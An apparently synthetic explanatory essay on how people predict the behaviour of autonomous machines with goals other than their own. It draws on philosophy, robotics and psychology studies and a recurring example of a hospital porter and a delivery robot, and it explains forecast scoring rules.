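# How people anticipate autonomous machines that do not share their goals

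## What does it mean to share a task with a machine that does not share your goals?

Autonomous machines act without a person steering them from moment to moment. Robots carry medicines along hospital corridors and haul shelves through warehouses, and in some cities cars drive themselves. Most people who meet such a machine did not send it, do not operate it and gain nothing from its reaching its destination, but they still have to get past it. To do that they must anticipate it, which means predicting its behavior early enough to act on the prediction. Philosophers, psychologists, roboticists and traffic researchers have all studied how people do this, mostly in separate literatures and with conflicting terminology.

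Suppose a hospital porter is pushing a trolley of clean linen towards a narrow doorway, and a delivery robot is approaching from the other side. They will reach the doorway at the same moment, and there is room for only one. The porter wants to go first. People easily say the same of the robot, in a loose sense, because its software has planned a route straight through.

*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes the narrow doorway among its staged encounters for testing robots that move around people, and requires the robot to wait outside if the person gets there first. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover a tie. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a paper from traffic research, describes the problem more generally. It treats an interaction on the road as a conflict over space, in which two parties are heading for the same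 place at the same time. Its five basic forms range from a blocked path to a head-on meeting with no room to swerve, as in the doorway.

The porter and the robot share a task only in a thin sense: what happens to the porter depends on what both of them do. Suppose that going first gains the porter a benefit *b* if the robot gives way, and costs *c* if it does not and they collide. Let *p* be the probability that the robot gives way. Compared with waiting, going first pays when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or in other words when

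$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a short wait, the porter should go only when more than 99 per cent sure that the robot will give way. (This leaves out the case in which both wait, which loses only seconds.) The robot's purpose does not appear in the inequality, so it matters to this decision only as a clue to *p*.

### Coordination and its neighbours

One taxonomy from the philosophy of human-machine interaction classifies encounters between a person and a machine by whether they share a goal and whether humans have fully anticipated what the machine might do.

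When the parties do not share a goal, the taxonomy calls their interaction coordination, meaning that each pursues its own objective and takes the other's activity into account. A virus scanner that runs only while half of a computer's memory is free coordinates with the user, and a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps its distance from the cat coordinates with the cat. When the parties do share a goal, the interaction is collaboration if humans have worked out the machine's range of behaviour in advance, and cooperation if they have not, typically because the machine learns. The philosophers illustrate cooperation with an imaginary solar-powered planetary rover that keeps taking winding detours through the shade. The scientists in the story let it carry on, and months later they discover energy fields that made the shaded route more energy-efficient. The philosophers reserve the remaining category,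 social partnership, for conscious beings who can treat one another as ends in themselves, and they think that no present machine qualifies.

The doorway is a case of coordination. The philosophers add that people rely on such a machine as they rely on a tool, so "trust" is the wrong word for the porter's attitude to it. People can count on it to behave in certain ways in foreseeable circumstances.

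The taxonomy's second question is less helpful to the porter than it looks, because the humans who anticipate the machine's options are its developers, not the porter. A robot whose every option is listed in a specification the porter has never seen may be as puzzling to the porter as one that taught itself. The taxonomy also applies the second question only where goals are shared, although a person facing a machine with other goals needs an answer at least as much.

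Other fields define these words differently. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots that work in connected fleets, proposes a test based on removing one participant. If the other can still finish its own part, the two were coordinating, and if not, they were collaborating. By this test, two robots at separate stations in one factory are coordinating even though they serve the same goal, whereas the philosophers' questions would class them as collaborating or cooperating. Both approaches class the porter and the robot at the doorway as coordinating. They pass the removal test because the porter could still get through without the robot. For most purposes two words are enough: coordination, where each adjusts to the other while pursuing its own objective, and cooperation, where they act together towards a common goal.

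### Machines with other goals, or none

A non-aligned system is a machine whose behaviour does not aim at the goals of the person it meets. It may have no relevant goal, like a floor scrubber that goes through the doorway every night because the doorway is on its fixed route. It may have a different goal, like the delivery robot, which is bringing medicines to a ward and would not be hindered if the linen arrived too. Or it may have a conflicting goal, as a security robot would if it were meant to keep trolleys out of that corridor.

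These differences change what the porter needs to know. For the scrubber, the porter needs only the timetable. The delivery robot's destination helps the porter predict which door it will take, and nobody has much reason to hide it. The security robot's purpose is also a clue, but people can dodge a guard they can predict, so its makers may prefer it to be hard to predict. The categories also overlap, because the porter and the delivery robot have merely different goals over a whole morning but conflicting ones for two seconds at the door.

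Non-alignment in this sense is a relation to one particular person and implies no fault. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses "misalignment" differently, to mean behaviour that violates the values of a stakeholder or of society, even when the user meant well. The delivery robot may do exactly what the pharmacy asked, offend nobody's values and still be non-aligned with the porter. A robot can also have the right goal and still behave badly. In an example from the same paper, a robot sets out to pick up a bag of chips and grips it so hard that it crushes them. Anyone who predicted the robot's behaviour from its goal alone would not have foreseen the crushing.

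Whether a machine decides anything for itself is a separate matter. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who argue that the sensible aim is to make misalignment acceptable because nobody can eliminate it, distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system, such as a driverless underground train, carries out sequences that its makers fixed in advance. It can respond differently to different inputs, but always by rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous system makes decisions of its own and usually learns. Autonomy comes in degrees. At the low end a machine finds its own way to a goal that somebody else has set; further up it sets itself sub-goals; at the far end it learns whatever it can, with no particular task in view. (By this strict standard many machines that people call autonomous are only automated.)

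Even an automated system, as opposed to an autonomous one, can be hard to predict. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a flight-simulator study that shows this. Pilots had programmed an approach to one runway, including altitude limits for the descent, when air traffic control switched them to another. When they entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did notice could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The computer was following a fixed rule and, in any ordinary sense, serving the pilots' goals.

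### What a shared goal does for prediction

So a shared goal does not guarantee prediction. Among people, though, it helps enormously, and the philosophy of action explains why. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, asks what two people need in order to travel to Boston together, as opposed to turning up on the same plane, and gives five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them make the trip.
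2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out bundling the other into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does (other things being equal).
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Bratman offers these as sufficient conditions for acting together but does not claim that they are necessary. They would also make a decent theory of prediction, though they are not meant as one. A traveller who knows that her companion has these intentions can predict much of what he will do, even if they have never travelled together. He will come to the airport, because staying at home would defeat his own plan. He will not make plans to be elsewhere that afternoon. If she has too many bags, he will take one, because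 he intends for her to get on the plane too. Bratman contrasts this with an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers on a crowded pavement avoid colliding. They respond to each other constantly but are not walking together.

If a second porter at the doorway is helping to move the same linen, the first can infer that she will hold the door. The first porter can't make the same inference about the delivery robot. It may well give way, but the porter has to learn that from some other source.

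Joint activity theory, which Klein and colleagues developed from the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation, names three requirements for working together. The parties need interpredictability, the ability to predict one another's actions with reasonable accuracy. This depends mainly on common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions that they share and keep repairing. They also need directability, so that each can change what the other is doing when circumstances change. These requirements rest on what the theory calls a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to keep signalling, mend misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. Suppose Bob is following Alice's car home from a party. If she has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly than usual and stays on simple roads. If Bob is unsure whether she agreed, a few turns down side streets may persuade him that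 she is lost, and he may stop following her.

Motorists in general are strangers who almost certainly share no goal beyond self-protection, yet they constantly coordinate at high speed. They rely on rules and signals for much of the coordination that a team gets from a shared purpose. A driver who is rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect the usual behavior. The compact still holds in a weak form, in that everyone keeps to the rules because everyone wants to get home.

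Klein and colleagues list four devices that people use to coordinate, and the porter can try each of them on the robot: agreement (waving it through), convention (keeping to the left), precedent (it gave way yesterday) and salience (the trolley is already halfway through the doorway). All four can work, but they can also fail in ways they seldom would with a person. The robot may be unable to detect a wave, and an overnight software update can make yesterday's precedent useless.

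In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact. They compared the best they could imagine to a young child, literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. That comparison is now a poor description of how machines handle language, but a related warning has held up better. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) observes that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that people may then hesitate to adapt their own behaviour to it.

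This depends less on a shared goal than the language of teams suggests. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) builds a questionnaire on the theory and works from eight traits of a good partner, including making its current state visible, knowing its own limits, being dependable and accepting direction. A delivery robot could have all of those without any stake in whether the linen arrives. It would lack the willingness to contribute to a joint result, which the theory also requires of partners. That lack would show in situations that no rule or signal covers. If a patient collapsed in the doorway, the porter would have a fair idea of what a colleague would do, but perhaps none of what the robot would do.

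### Predictable to whom, and in what conditions?

Whether the delivery robot is predictable has no answer until someone specifies who is predicting it and in what circumstances. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the general point that many things look unpredictable until somebody finds the pattern, so that predictability depends on the power of the predictor. Its measure of unpredictability, in the simplest version and slightly abridged, is

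$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here *s* is the system, *u* its user and *i* the situation. *V* is the outcome in question and *v* is what actually happens. *F* is the set of forecasting methods the observer can use with limited time, data and computing power, and *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts. *Q* is the average penalty for the best forecaster in *F*. *PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts the same approach to language models. In both works *V* is a measure of success, such as a correct answer or a safe trip. The porter can instead use *V* for whether the robot gives way.

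Suppose the robot gives way in 70 per cent of meetings at the doorway. It gives way unless its battery is low, and an amber lamp lights up when it is. Forecasts of whether it will give way can be judged by the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for giving way and 0 for not. A visitor who knows only the 70 per cent figure can do no better than forecast 0.7 every time, for an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A porter who has learned what the lamp means can predict the same robot correctly every time, so the porter's penalty is 0.

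If the linen is stacked high enough to hide the lamp, the porter's score returns to 0.21, even though the robot and the porter's knowledge of it are unchanged. If the robot is replaced with one that decides at random and gives way seven times in ten, the visitor, the porter and the robot's own engineers all score 0.21, and no amount of experience will lower that score.

Average performance does not show how well people can predict when a system will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy the weather is, so a passenger could plan around either by checking the map or the weather. Predicting the success of two more requires both pieces of information. For the last two, no simple rule based on bends and fog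 predicts success.

An account of how people anticipate robots should include the observer's state of mind as well as their knowledge. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports hallway research in which the effects of movement meant to reveal a robot's intent varied with whether the person was distracted. Anticipation also requires predicting the robot's movement early enough to act on it. If a loaded trolley takes a second and a half to stop, a porter who correctly predicts the robot's movement one second before reaching the doorway cannot stop in time.

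A machine can have a low *Q* and still behave badly. A robot that rammed every trolley would score zero with anyone who had watched it for a morning, and the porter would learn to use another door. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore pairs the measure with a "validity envelope", the range of conditions in which an observer can reliably forecast a good outcome. For the delivery robot and a porter who knows about the lamp, the envelope includes encounters where the lamp is in plain view and unlit.

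## How do people work out what a machine will do next?

The porter can predict the delivery robot's behavior in several ways, and most people would mix them without noticing. The porter can look at the robot's current state, recall what its makers built it to do, or ask what it would be sensible for the robot to do. People can also follow a movement by rehearsing it in their own motor system, rely on what happened last time or, at a first meeting, go by the robot's appearance. These methods require different knowledge and fail in different circumstances.

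### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three of these methods, which he called stances, using the example of someone guessing a chess computer's next move.

A person taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. If the corridor floor is wet, the porter can expect the robot to need more room to stop, and if a bandage is wound round one wheel, the robot will probably veer. Only this stance allows people to predict a breakdown. It is impractical for predicting what the software will make the robot do, because the porter would have to trace the state of every circuit.

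A person using the design stance predicts what a machine will do from what its parts are for, and assumes that the parts work. For example, a porter might see the robot's amber low-battery lamp and predict that the robot will not give way. The porter doesn't need to know how batteries work, but the prediction depends on the lamp working properly.

A person who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. The porter reasons that the robot "wants" to reach the ward and "knows" that the trolley is there and that a collision would delay it more than a short wait, so it will wait. To make this prediction, the porter works out the most rational action given the robot's goals, constraints and information, including any misinformation.

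The intentional stance lets people predict a machine's behavior without knowing its design. According to Dennett, even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, but an opponent could do fairly well by looking for the best move. However, the intentional stance requires an extra assumption, that the machine is well designed. Predictions from either stance fail if the machine malfunctions, but intentional predictions also fail if the machine works as designed and the design is poor. Dennett called intentional predictions "very precarious" and credited programmers for how often they came true.

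None of this requires the robot to have a mind, since the prediction is the same whether the porter talks about the robot's beliefs or its stored data. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as purely practical, and people can switch. A computer's opponent takes the intentional stance towards it, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. The intentional stance is useful when a machine is well designed for its goals and the other methods are too laborious. It may add little at the doorway if the lamp is in view, because a porter who knows the rule can just look at it. Someone reasoning from goals could argue equally well that a robot low on power will hurry to its charger or that it will stop to save energy.

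### Efficient means to a goal

Roboticists have turned the assumption of rationality into a formula. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, uses it to help a robot predict a person, on the assumption that people are approximately rational and so tend to do what brings them more reward. Turned round, so that a person is predicting a robot that has a few separate options, it becomes

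$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{R(a,\,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a',\,g)}}$$

Here *a* is an action, *g* is the robot's goal, and *R* is the total reward that the action would bring a robot with that goal. The sum is over every action the robot could take. An action's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so one extra unit of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives. The best action is always the most likely, but every other action keeps some probability, so the formula allows for a robot that makes mistakes.

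Suppose the robot's software assigns a penalty of 4 units to waiting at the doorway, because of the delay, and 6 units to pressing on, because it would pass close to people. The probability that the robot waits is then 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or about 0.88. The porter in the earlier example needed to be more than 99 per cent sure, which would require the penalty for pressing on to exceed the penalty for waiting by more than 4.6 units.

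Now suppose the makers had set the penalty for pressing on at 3 units instead of 6. The probability of waiting would fall to about 0.27. The robot looks the same and is going to the same ward. The only change is in how its software weighs a near miss against a delay. That weighting is part of the robot's reward, and the porter can't see it or work it out from where the robot is going.

The same formula lets an observer work backwards from actions to goals. The observer starts with a belief *b*(*g*) about how likely each goal is, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that goal:

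$$b'(g) \propto b(g)\,P(a \mid g)$$

The porter might start out thinking the robot is equally likely to be going to the ward or the laundry. If the porter then sees it make a turn that has a probability of 0.88 on the way to the ward and 0.12 on the way to the laundry, the chance that it is going to the ward rises to 88 per cent.

When the robot and the porter are predicting each other, each one's best action depends on what the other does. Dragan treats this as a game but argues against simply solving it, because the computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria when the two sides want different things, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. In one of Dragan's simplifications, the robot assumes that the person will take its plan as fixed and respond as best they can. The porter could make the same assumption about the robot, but would be wrong if the robot had already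 committed to the doorway.

It is less certain how closely any of this resembles what people do when a machine approaches them. In a doctoral thesis on pedestrians and automated vehicles, Tzigieras (2025) found that researchers had proposed goal estimation as a mechanism but had not modelled it in real, moving encounters between the two.

### Simulating the movement

People make some predictions too quickly to reason about goals. When they watch someone reach for a cup, they seem to simulate how the movement will continue in their own motor system. Psychologists test this by briefly hiding an action from view and asking observers whether it resumes at the right point. *Action simulation*, a review of such experiments, reports that observers distinguished correctly timed continuations from mistimed ones with high accuracy.

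People can judge an object's weight by watching a robot handle it. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* describes an experiment by Sciutti and colleagues in which participants watched films of a person or the humanoid robot iCub handling an object. The object always looked the same but weighed anything from 100 to 400 grams, and participants had to judge its weight. They were as accurate with the robot as with the person, but the experimenters had programmed iCub's movements to vary with weight as human movements do.

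The porter's motor system is much less useful for predicting how a box on wheels will move. Even when a humanoid robot performs human actions, visual areas of the observer's brain respond more strongly than they do to a person performing them. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* interprets this as something like an error signal set off by the robot's unfamiliar shape and dynamics. People's beliefs about a movement matter too. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* cites work by Stanley and colleagues in which the degree to which a movement interfered with observers' own movements depended on whether they thought it was human. Simulation therefore probably helps most with robot arms that move like human arms, and least with machines like the one in the corridor.

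### What can the robot perceive?

To predict a robot's behaviour from its goals, people also need to know what information it has. The delivery robot may give way to every trolley it detects and still hit one it has not detected. Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that people have trouble predicting or explaining a robot because they must judge what it knows about its surroundings, and most do not understand its sensors. The porter can usually tell from a glance whether a colleague has seen the trolley, but might not know that a robot has a laser scanner at ankle height and nothing above it.

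When people first meet a machine, they have little except its appearance to judge it by. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews why people see machines as human-like, and lists eyes, an emotional tone and natural language among the superficial resemblances that encourage this. It coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A delivery robot with two painted eyes and a polite recorded "excuse me" would encourage the porter to assume that it can see and understand, regardless of what its sensors can do.

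*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested such assumptions on 155 people in four experiments. Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot whose job was to point to whichever of two baskets held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before either moved, which showed where they expected the robot to point.

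When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people whose glances revealed a prediction expected the robot to point to the old location, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, a person would have seen the switch, but only 6 of 10 expected the robot to get it right. People were readier to credit the robot with human limitations than with human abilities, although the numbers are small. (The robot in the video could not see at all. The researchers had staged its answers.)

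Participants then had the chance to learn. One group saw a robot that could apparently see through the opaque curtain, and the other saw a robot that could not see through the transparent one. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions was 26, 64, 73, 75 and 69 per cent. Most of the improvement came after a single observation. Accuracy then levelled off, and more than a quarter of predictions were still wrong in the last trial.

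This improvement helps the porter, who meets the robot every day, but is little help to a visitor who meets it once. Participants may have improved without learning what the robot believed, because a simple rule such as "it always points to the wrong basket" would have produced the same result. It is also unclear whether reading about the robot first can replace this experience. In a further experiment, participants who had read what the robot could and could not perceive made 63 per cent correct predictions, against 44 per cent for those who had not, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The information clearly helped only with the robot that could see through an opaque curtain.

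### Does attributing a mind improve prediction?

In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) separate four questions that research on robots and minds tends to conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing those states helps people predict them. The answers can differ. Someone watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn can tell that he is angry and predict what he will do if he catches them, without believing that a drawing has feelings. Thellman and Ziemke surveyed the literature and found plenty of evidence that people attribute mental states to robots, but hardly any on whether this helps people predict what robots will do.

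The best-known questionnaire on the subject comes from *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 106 Italian speakers viewed 34 short photo stories about the robot iCub. Under each story, they moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's actions, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. On a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), the average was 40.73.

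Scores varied widely around that average. The story that people explained most mechanically scored 10, and the one they explained most mentally scored 78. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the slider. Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. The two stories with the highest scores each included a person and the two with the lowest did not, but the number of people in a story did not account for the overall pattern. So the stance people take depends on both the situation and the observer. But participants were choosing between explanations of something that had already happened, not predicting what iCub would do next.

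What people say about a robot may also differ from how they treat it. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) describes how people intuitively treat robots as if they had minds, but often call them programmed machines when stating an opinion. A porter with one second to decide may well act on the intuition and later describe the robot to a researcher as a machine. People also seem less sure of themselves with robots. In an earlier experiment, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, participants explained a humanoid's behaviour in much the same mental terms as a person's, though Marchesi and colleagues note that they did so with less confidence.

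Indirect evidence suggests that people can get along with a machine without attributing much of a mind to it. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine partner. People attributed clearly less agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action, to the machines. Yet their strategic choices in economic games, how well they performed tasks and how much they adapted to their partner did not differ significantly between the two. The review included only studies in which the machine performed as well as the human partner, so it is less informative about machines that behave in unfamiliar ways.

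The way a machine is described can change what people think it is like. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more to make people see a mind in it, including the capacity to think as well as to feel, while calling it autonomous did more to make them see AI as a threat. Sentience also made an AI seem autonomous more than autonomy made it seem sentient. If this carries over to robots, a hospital that advertises its robot as caring may lead people to expect it to use its own judgement at the doorway, when it follows a fixed rule. However, Pauketat and colleagues measured attitudes and impressions, and did not test people's predictions against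 a machine's actual behaviour.

### Predicting an AI and a human at the same task

In *Human control redressed* (2023), Kandul, Micheli and colleagues checked people's predictions against actual outcomes, using a video game in which the player has to land a spaceship between two flags on the moon. First, 119 students in Zurich played 30 rounds themselves and landed safely about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator, and guessed whether each would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but received no feedback along the way. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often. Only some participants knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

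| Correct guesses (%) | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who knew who was flying | 61.6 | 69.8 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Participants who did not know | 58.6 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Overall, people were about nine percentage points less accurate about the AI. They beat a coin toss in every condition, but that is a low bar. Because 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, anyone who guessed "success" every time would have been right 60 per cent of the time. Combining the figures for successes and failures gives about 58 or 59 per cent for the AI and 66 to 68 per cent for the human. So when the AI was flying, watching more than half of the landing left people no better off than always giving the same answer would have done. (In fairness, nobody had told them how often the landings succeeded.)

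Participants did not notice the gap. When asked how many landings they had guessed correctly, they gave practically the same estimates for the AI and the human. People who played the game better were more confident but no more accurate.

Knowing whether a human or the AI was flying made no significant difference to accuracy, so people's ideas about AI do not explain the gap. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to how the AI flew. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing pad before bringing it down, whereas the AI tended to fly outside the flags and slide in along the ground. People who had learned to play the human way might have thought a ship well outside the flags was in trouble. The experiment involved only one game and one AI, and participants predicted success or failure, not particular movements. With feedback, they might have learned the AI's habits, as people did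 with the robot behind the curtain.

### Human goals and human failures

The main objection to the intentional stance is that people rarely apply it in the bare form that Dennett described. When they do not know a machine's goals, they tend to fill in their own. Dennett conceded that the stance is a kind of anthropomorphising but called it "conceptually innocent". Someone could use it on creatures from another planet by assuming only that they perceive, act and are rational, not that they share human tastes or fears.

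In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o, a language model, would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose for themselves than to what the model chose.

People also attribute human insight to robots. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf (2023) showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman distracted a robot and moved a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained what the robot did next by saying that it believed someone was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots of this kind act on beliefs about objects and have no working grasp of what people are thinking. The participants who credited the robot with suspicion were also less willing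 to accept an unfair offer from it in a negotiation.

A machine's failures are even harder to predict. People can often see a human failure coming because they recognise tiredness, distraction or anger. A robot may go through the same doorway a thousand times and then fail to detect a trolley because its camera can't distinguish white linen from a white wall. People can't foresee this by taking the intentional stance, because that means assuming the machine will do the sensible thing. Many correct predictions don't help much if they were all made under ordinary conditions.

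People are also slow to abandon the stance when it misleads them. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise their ideas about what the other party knows or wants, and only later question whether it is rational. That is usually sensible with people. But suppose the robot stops just short of the doorway because a wheel has jammed. The porter concludes that it has seen the trolley and is waiting, and walks in front of it, but the robot will carry on if the wheel comes free.

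A defender of the intentional stance can reply that these mistakes are about what to attribute, and give no reason to stop attributing goals and beliefs altogether. A porter who knew the robot's real goals and sensors could still reason from them and would avoid most of the errors. But the porter would have to get that knowledge another way, such as from the design stance or long experience. Even then, only the physical stance would have revealed the jammed wheel.

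## How is a person's ability to predict a machine measured?

Someone who saw the porter step in front of the robot with the jammed wheel could not tell whether the porter had predicted wrongly, taken a gamble or not thought about the robot at all. Researchers use three kinds of measure to tell such cases apart, and the results often conflict. Objective measures score people's forecasts of what a machine will do. Behavioural measures record what people do near the machine, such as stopping it, hesitating, flinching or looking ahead to where it is going. Subjective measures are people's ratings of how predictable the machine feels.

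### Scoring forecasts

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to predict its next action from six options, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first. When the robot gave no signal, about 14 per cent of answers were right, roughly what guessing would achieve. When it leaned or gestured to show what it was about to do, accuracy rose to about 44 per cent, but average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

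Researchers can check a person's confidence against results if it is given as a percentage, but not if it is a rating such as 5 out of 7, because nobody knows how often a 5 should be right. A person is calibrated if the things they call 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage they use. Accuracy does not measure calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a right-or-wrong score depends only on which side of a threshold a forecast falls, so with a threshold of 50 per cent, forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent count the same.

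The logarithmic score takes confidence into account. For each encounter *i*, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the observer gave to whatever then happened. The score is the average of the natural logarithms over *n* encounters:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The best possible score is 0, which an observer gets by being certain and right every time. Worse forecasts get more negative scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reverses the sign, so that lower is better. It classes the score as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. A porter who thinks the robot is 80 per cent likely to give way should therefore expect a worse score from saying 99 per cent.

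Suppose two observers each forecast whether the delivery robot will give way in ten encounters, and each is right in eight. One always states 80 per cent confidence and the other always states 99 per cent. Their scores are

$$0.8\ln 0.80 + 0.2\ln 0.20 \approx -0.50$$

$$0.8\ln 0.99 + 0.2\ln 0.01 \approx -0.93$$

The two observers are equally accurate, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from calibration. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would have scored −0.69, better than the observer who said 99 per cent. Almost all of that observer's penalty comes from the two wrong predictions.

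The difference in the observers' confidence affects what each would do at the doorway. If a collision is 50 times as bad as a short wait, going first makes sense only when the robot is more than about 98 per cent likely to give way. Suppose both observers predicted in all ten encounters that it would, one with 80 per cent confidence and the other with 99 per cent. The first would have waited every time, while the second would have gone first every time and collided on the two occasions when the robot did not give way.

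Good calibration isn't enough for a good score. The visitor who always forecasts 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated but scores −0.61, while the porter who can read the amber lamp scores 0. *Calibeating* (2022) separates a forecaster's logarithmic score into calibration and refinement, which is how well the forecaster sorts occasions into groups with different outcomes. The visitor's entire shortfall is in refinement.

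The choice of score can change which observer ranks higher. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the observer who always says 99 per cent gets about 0.20 and the one who always says 50 gets 0.25, which reverses their order. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns that strictly proper scores can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters, and recommends always including the logarithmic score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the logarithmic score also favours caution. If the true chance is 80 per cent, it ranks a forecast of 70 above one of 90, whereas the Brier score treats them as equally good. The logarithmic score therefore suits situations where overconfidence gets people hurt. However, if even one event happens that the observer gave no chance, the score becomes minus infinity, however good the other forecasts were.

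Studies of people and robots use few of these refinements. Neither the robot videos nor the moon-landing experiment yielded a percentage for each forecast, so nobody can calculate a logarithmic score from them. Forecasting tasks also give people time to think and usually a list of possible answers, but the porter at the doorway has neither. Cohen and colleagues caution that online videos may exaggerate how well explicit signals work.

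### What people do near the machine

Behavioural measures test prediction without interrupting people to ask for a forecast. One of the oldest tracks where people look. A look is predictive if it reaches an object before a moving hand does, and reactive otherwise. Researchers score the difference in arrival times. *Congruency of gaze metrics in action, imagery and action observation* describes work by Flanagan and Johansson in which people watching someone stack blocks looked ahead to the next point of contact, much as they did when stacking the blocks themselves. In *Perception of Individual and Joint Action in Infants and Adults*, even nine-month-olds looked at the goal before the hand reached it, on average. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants start to look ahead of a human hand at about seven months, but ahead of a mechanical claw only some months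 later.

Predictive looks show where someone expects a machine to go, but not how sure they are or whether they expect it to stop on the way. People may also look somewhere only because the robot is looking there. An experiment in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* addresses this with the humanoid robot iCub and two bottles. Participants hear a cue about having a drink or doing the laundry, which makes one bottle relevant. The robot then looks at one bottle, a letter appears briefly beneath either bottle, and participants report the letter. If they use the robot's gaze less when it looks at the irrelevant bottle, they must be comparing its gaze with their own expectation.

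Hesitation shows in how people walk. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* treats lower acceleration and a more regular path as signs that a person is coping well with a robot in a hallway. However, someone who has no idea what the robot will do can also walk smoothly by staying very far from it.

Interventions seem to be clearer evidence of what a person expects, since someone who grabs a robot presumably expects it to go wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm onto the right course whenever they chose. The researchers had fixed every path in advance, so they knew whether each attempt would have succeeded if left alone.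 The arm was set to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the other half.

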